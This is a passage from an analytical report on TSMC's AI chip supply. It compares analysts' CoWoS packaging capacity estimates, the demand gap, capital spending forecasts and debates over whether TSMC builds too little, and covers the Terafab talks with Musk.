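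TSMC's more modest claim, that adding even a few plants, let alone 36, was "incredibly risky" in Metz and Mickle's account, has aged badly. TSMC has since added more than a few, and it still can't meet demand. At its usual pace, a fab approved in early 2024 would have reached full output between 2027 and 2029, and TSMC now expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. TSMC would very probably have found buyers for the output of several extra fabs, so its flat spending in 2024 looks like a mistake.

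None of this shows that building 36 fabs would have been right. The fabs TSMC did build are full, but 36 might not have been. The Emirates' money would not have removed the danger for TSMC, because empty fabs push down prices for every fab, whoever paid for them. American officials also worried that building sensitive technology in the Emirates could give China access to it. Altman was right that the industry was building too little, but Wei had good reason to reject a plan of that size. OpenAI's own figure of hundreds of billions is much closer to what TSMC later pledged, though OpenAI's figure included data centres and TSMC's does not.

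### Texas and Terafab

TSMC has since been more open to another outsider with very large plans, Elon Musk, who wants to build a chip manufacturing complex in Texas called Terafab. When a shareholder asked Wei about it in June 2026, he wished it "good luck" and said it would take a long time, according to KrASIA's *TSMC "not afraid of competition" as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck*. The plan was for a million wafers a month, which would take about 33 fabs if each made 30,000, nearly as many fabs as Altman reportedly had in mind.

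Four months later TSMC was in talks with Terafab. Chen (2026), in *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab*, described the October earnings call as the first public acknowledgement of the talks. Wei called Terafab a project of a customer that planned to build a fab, and said TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of the capacity. When an analyst asked whether TSMC would own and operate the plants, he said various arrangements were possible but TSMC had to operate the plants. He left open who would own them.

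Musk has described the arrangement differently. ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026) quoted him as saying earlier that month that "we will build and run the fab", with TSMC subleasing part of it at most. Wei and Musk could both get what they want if TSMC leased and ran one section while Musk's company ran the rest. If Musk means to run the whole site, they disagree about the one condition Wei has set.

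The condition makes sense for TSMC. Wei said in July that the business depends on technology, manufacturing and customers' trust, and TSMC would put all three at risk if another company ran its process. But a building that someone else has paid for could save TSMC money and construction time. TSMC would still have to install the tools and ramp up production, so a deal in late 2026 would do little to ease the shortage in 2027.

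TSMC may also build in Texas on its own. Wei confirmed in October that the company was considering sites outside Arizona, including in Texas, and had sent teams to evaluate the state. He said most of TSMC's large American customers were asking for more capacity. The company has not announced a site, a budget or a date.

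## How analysts' estimates compare with TSMC's projections

TSMC publishes its spending and revenue, but it gives only growth rates for CoWoS capacity, so every estimate of how many wafers it can package in a month comes from outside the company. Analysts largely agree about capacity in 2024 and 2025 but much less about 2027, and they have repeatedly had to raise their forecasts.

### Capacity in 2024 and 2025

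Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives the best-documented estimates in its *Methodology*. It put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch took these figures from the website SemiWiki and the research firm TrendForce, and assumed that capacity rose steadily between those dates.

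If the figures are right, TSMC at least quadrupled its CoWoS capacity in two years. The smallest increase consistent with them, from 16,000 to 65,000, is slightly more than fourfold. TSMC's packaging revenue alone was not enough to confirm that capacity had quadrupled.

Epoch's estimates also help explain why packaging revenue grew by only about 70% in 2025. Epoch estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $4.0 billion on CoWoS in 2024 and $8.3 billion in 2025. That leaves about $3 billion in 2024 and $4 billion in 2025 for the rest of TSMC's packaging business, so CoWoS revenue could double while total packaging revenue grew more slowly. The split is rough, because Epoch had to assume a price for each packaged wafer.

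Forecasts of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2025 were fairly accurate. In August 2024 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news and research company, expected capacity to exceed 65,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Two months later TechPowerUp reported a forecast of 80,000, which was a little high.

DIGITIMES's forecast for 2026 was less accurate. In June 2025 it expected TSMC's CoWoS capacity to reach 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, because it thought growth in Nvidia's shipments would slow. A year later, equipment makers were saying that capacity would end 2026 above 130,000 wafers a month, according to Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), which relayed a newer DIGITIMES report.

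TSMC was too cautious as well. In May 2024 it planned to expand CoWoS capacity by 60% a year through 2026, as Shilov (2024), in *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026*, reported. From the middle of Epoch's range for the end of 2023, that gives

14,500 × 1.6³ ≈ 59,000 wafers a month

by the end of 2026. On Epoch's figures TSMC passed that level at least a year early.

### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

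Most recent estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 fall between 120,000 and 140,000 wafers a month. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reported that range from institutional investors in June, along with 50,000 to 60,000 of new capacity at outside packaging companies. Morgan Stanley had raised its forecast from 100,000 to between 120,000 and 130,000, according to iTiger's *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast*. The Taiwanese news site TechNews reported that Mizuho raised its forecast from 120,000 to 140,000 in July. Epoch's range for the end of 2026, 90,000 to 110,000, looks too low compared with these estimates.

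The range of estimates for 2027 is much wider. In March, KGI's *Further upside for CoWoS capacity expansion* (2026) raised the brokerage's end-2027 forecast from 155,000 to 170,000. By July, Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) was reporting market talk of 200,000 or more. According to Eastmoney, optimists expected 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) also gives 260,000, but for 2028.

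The equipment and expansion schedule favours the lower figures. Chen reported in July that packaging equipment took at least seven to nine months to arrive and that TSMC had not yet divided its orders among suppliers. KGI expected most of the 2027 expansion to come in the second half of the year, too late to add much to that year's output.

| Period | Wafers | Measure | Source and date | Method |
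|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Monthly rate | Epoch AI, 2026 | Industry reports |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Monthly rate | Epoch AI, 2026 | Industry reports |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Monthly rate | Epoch AI, 2026 | Industry reports |
| End of 2025 | Over 65,000 | Monthly rate | DIGITIMES, August 2024 | Research forecast |
| End of 2026 | 88,000 | Monthly rate | DIGITIMES, June 2025 | Research forecast |
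| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | Monthly rate | TrendForce, June 2026 | Investors' estimates |
| End of 2026 | Over 130,000 | Monthly rate | Eastmoney, July 2026 | Equipment makers |
| End of 2027 | 170,000 | Monthly rate | KGI, March 2026 | Broker's own checks |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Monthly rate | Chen, July 2026 | Market talk |
| By 2028 | 260,000 | Monthly rate | AsiaAI.FYI, September 2026 | Taiwanese press report |
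| 2025, all customers | 580,000–625,000 | Annual total | Epoch AI | Monthly rates added up, shifted eight weeks |
| 2025, Nvidia only | 377,000 | Annual total | Epoch AI, 2026 | Chip sales and inventories |
| 2026, TSMC and rivals | 1,313,000 | Annual total | DIGITIMES, June 2025 | Research forecast |

The monthly rates have to be added up over each year to compare them with the annual totals. If TSMC's rate rises evenly from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 200,000 at the end of 2027, the company can package 1.2 million wafers in 2026 and about 2 million in 2027. TSMC alone would then package nearly as many wafers in 2026 as DIGITIMES had expected from the whole industry.

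TSMC's latest projection offers a partial check on the 2027 forecasts. At its May 2026 symposium, TSMC said CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. At 80% a year, capacity would multiply by about 19 over the five years. Reaching 200,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 would therefore imply about 10,600 at the end of 2022, which fits Epoch's 13,000 to 16,000 a year later. Reaching 260,000 would imply a start of 13,800, which leaves little room for growth in 2023. But TSMC said "more than" 80% and may have raised its plans since May, so this doesn't rule out the higher figure.

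### From wafers to accelerators

Epoch estimates the size of each accelerator's connecting layer from the processors and HBM stacks that sit on it, and works out how many such layers fit on a 300 mm wafer. Its formula, rearranged, is

accelerators = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × share that work.

Larger packages reduce the number that fit on a wafer by more than their area suggests, because big rectangles waste more of a round wafer's edge. TSMC's largest package in production is the size of 5.5 reticles, and it plans one the size of 14 reticles for 2028. If both are square and the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, a wafer holds at most ten of the current packages, which are about 69 mm on a side, but only three of the planned ones, which are about 110 mm on a side.

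With a 98% yield, 130,000 wafers would produce 1.27 million of the smaller packages or 382,000 of the larger. Although each larger package has about two and a half times the area, the total packaged area would be about a quarter less. TSMC is developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel that wastes less area at the edges. TrendForce reported in June that pilot production would start in mid-2027, with mass production in 2028 or 2029.

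The same problem arises with the wafers that hold the processors. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) asked what would happen if TSMC gave AI companies a quarter of the N3 wafers it had planned for smartphones in 2026. Those 109,000 wafers would make about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 chips. That is roughly 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer, so estimating the number of accelerators from a wafer count requires knowing which company's chips are being made. Each chip would also need memory and packaging.

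### How far demand exceeds supply

In July, Sanders put the analysts' range of 30% to 50% to Wei. He said the analysts had assumed the shortage could be solved within three or four years, and he suspected the true gap was much larger. Jeff Su, TSMC's head of investor relations, replied "those are your numbers", and Wei gave none of his own. If demand is 30% above supply, 23% of demand is unmet. If it is 50% above supply, a third is unmet. Wei's phrase "very big" gives no reason to think the analysts' range was too high.

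Investors had a smaller figure for packaging, according to TrendForce. They estimated that the CoWoS gap was about 20% in June and would fall to 10% by the end of 2026. This is hard to reconcile with Wei's statement a month later that packaging was limiting his customers' growth. Chiam and colleagues had written in March that N3 wafers were the main bottleneck and that CoWoS was easing, because TSMC planned its packaging to match the wafers it could make. TSMC may since have got more N3 wafers from its fabs than its packaging lines could handle. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that N3, N2 and CoWoS were all still in short supply.

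Epoch's data suggest that the packaging shortage had eased once before. Epoch estimated that the four designers used 98% to 99% of CoWoS supply in the winter of 2024–25, but only 83% to 86% from the second quarter of 2025. By the end of the year they were taking 97% of the world's HBM, so memory may have limited accelerator production more than packaging did. Yet Wei called packaging very tight in October 2025.

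Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* warns that the share of CoWoS not attributed to the four designers includes purchases by other designers and errors in the model as well as spare capacity, and that the annual figures are more reliable than the quarterly ones. Even the annual figures depend on the method. Epoch put the four designers' share in 2025 at about 87% in one analysis and over 90% in another, which estimated the chips held in inventory differently.

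Epoch's estimates of demand are close to JP Morgan's for some customers. Epoch estimates 187,000 CoWoS wafers for Nvidia in 2024, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For AMD in 2025, Epoch estimates 55,000 and JP Morgan 52,000. Epoch also cites SemiWiki's similar figures for AMD's and Google's shares, but these are weaker support because Epoch's estimate of total supply comes partly from SemiWiki.

TSMC's reported revenue provides a more independent check on Epoch's estimate. Wei said in January that AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of revenue in 2025, or roughly $21 billion to $23 billion. Epoch estimates that the four designers spent about $15 billion on processor wafers and CoWoS together. TSMC's figure also includes HBM controllers and other designers' accelerators, which explains some of the difference, but Epoch may be undercounting too.

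Morgan Stanley estimated that OpenAI's chip projects would need 259,000 CoWoS wafers a year by 2027, according to Longport's *Morgan Stanley*. That is about an eighth of the 2 million that TSMC could package that year if it reaches 200,000 a month, so OpenAI's plans alone do not explain the shortage. The bank thought TSMC could supply the wafers, and expected HBM and package substrates to be the tighter limits.

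### How fast the gap could close

The length of the shortage depends on how much faster supply grows than demand. Suppose that demand starts 40% above supply and grows 50% a year, while supply grows 70% a year. They meet when

1.4 × 1.5ᵗ = 1.7ᵗ

t = ln 1.4 ÷ ln(1.7 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 2.7 years.

If supply grows 60% a year instead, the shortage lasts about 5.2 years, and at 50% it never ends. Small errors in either growth rate move the end date by years, which may be why Wei describes 2028 to 2029 only as a hope.

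In July, Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs asked Wei whether the capacity growth rates TSMC had shown at its May symposium still held. She said the charts showed N2 capacity growing about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and N3 and N5 together growing 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. Wei seemed surprised that TSMC had shown these figures, then said "now is bigger". His October forecast that N2 capacity would more than double in 2027 supports this.

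AI customers can also get wafers that would otherwise go to phone and PC chips. Chiam and colleagues expected AI chips to take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Even if TSMC added no capacity, that shift would give AI customers over 40% more N3 wafers. A shift that large couldn't happen again, because only 14% of N3 output would be left for everything else, including phones and PCs.

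The growth of demand is harder to estimate. In the published transcript of Lu's January comparison between growth in tokens and TSMC's AI revenue, he says that AI revenue was growing 15% a year. This is almost certainly a transcription error, because he spoke of more than 50% a moment later and TSMC's own forecast was in the mid-to-high 50s. His token figure may be wrong in the transcript too, so the comparison can't reliably show how fast demand was outgrowing supply.

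Wei answered that each Nvidia chip does two or three times the work of one from the previous generation. But a Blackwell GPU joins two large processor dies, while its predecessor, Hopper, had one. Some of the gain therefore came from using more silicon, so work per wafer rose less than work per chip.

### Spending forecasts for 2027

Analysts expect TSMC to keep raising its capital expenditure. For 2027, Goldman Sachs forecast $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, while the average forecast was $75 billion, according to Bloomberg figures that 张 cited in October. These forecasts are respectively 37%, 45% and 21% above $62 billion, the midpoint of TSMC's 2026 budget.

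Goldman raised its forecast for TSMC's 2028 spending to $98 billion, according to a headline beside 张's report. On Goldman's figures, TSMC would spend about $245 billion from 2026 to 2028, well over double the $101 billion of the previous three years. In January, Lu asked whether TSMC could spend $200 billion over the next three years, and Huang would not give a number.

Most of this money would come too late to ease the present shortage, because at the pace Wei has described, spending in 2027 would produce most of its supply in 2029 and 2030.

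### The argument that TSMC builds too little

Ben Thompson made the best-known case against TSMC's caution in January 2026, in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. He argued that TSMC had put a "TSMC brake" on AI by cutting its capital expenditure in 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT appeared and while the big cloud companies were sharply raising theirs. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all said that demand exceeded their supply, so they were losing revenue because they didn't have enough chips.

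Thompson called TSMC's behaviour "extremely rational". TSMC pays for an idle fab, while its customers bear most of the cost of a shortage. An invented example shows how far apart their interests can be. Say a wafer sells for $20,000, costs $4,000 in materials, power and staff, and carries $10,000 of depreciation. Capacity for one more wafer earns TSMC $6,000 if the wafer sells and loses it $10,000 if it doesn't. TSMC gains on average only if the chance of a sale is above

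10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 6,000) = 62.5%.

If the chip designer and the cloud provider would together earn another $30,000 from the chips on that wafer, a sale is worth $36,000 to the three companies combined. The capacity is then worth building for the group if the chance of a sale is above 22%. If the chance is between 22% and 62.5%, building would benefit the group but not TSMC alone, so customers are right to complain even though TSMC is right not to build.

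Thompson argued that the remedy is competition, because asking TSMC to build more means asking it to take on a risk it has already declined, but it would invest more if it feared losing customers to Samsung or Intel. There are signs of this pressure. Chiam and colleagues reported that Samsung had won some of Tesla's chip programmes and a place in Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. TSMC has also raised its 2026 budget since Thompson wrote, from the 32% increase he calculated to about 52% in July. Wei attributed the change to demand and tool prices, not to rivals.

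TSMC argues that customers request more than they will buy, especially when supply is short, and that it would be left with the empty fabs if it built enough to meet those requests. Finished chips can pile up even in a shortage. Epoch cited a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200 GPUs at the end of 2025, and thought Nvidia probably meant to sell them in China once export licences came through. American export rules had already stranded at least 600,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips in spring 2025. The cause was government policy rather than weak demand, but a foundry with spare capacity would suffer from either.

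Customers who are sure of their forecasts could take on some of the risk by paying for capacity in advance or promising to buy a minimum amount. This would be a more convincing sign of demand than another request for wafers. In the invented example, a customer that agreed to cover $8,000 of the $10,000 loss on an unsold wafer would lower TSMC's threshold from 62.5% to 25%.

Thompson's argument is more persuasive for 2023 and 2024 than for 2026. By March 2026, TSMC lacked the cleanroom space to install more N3 tools, according to Chiam and colleagues. KGI listed land and trained staff among the limits on packaging. A bigger budget in 2026 could have added little supply before 2028.
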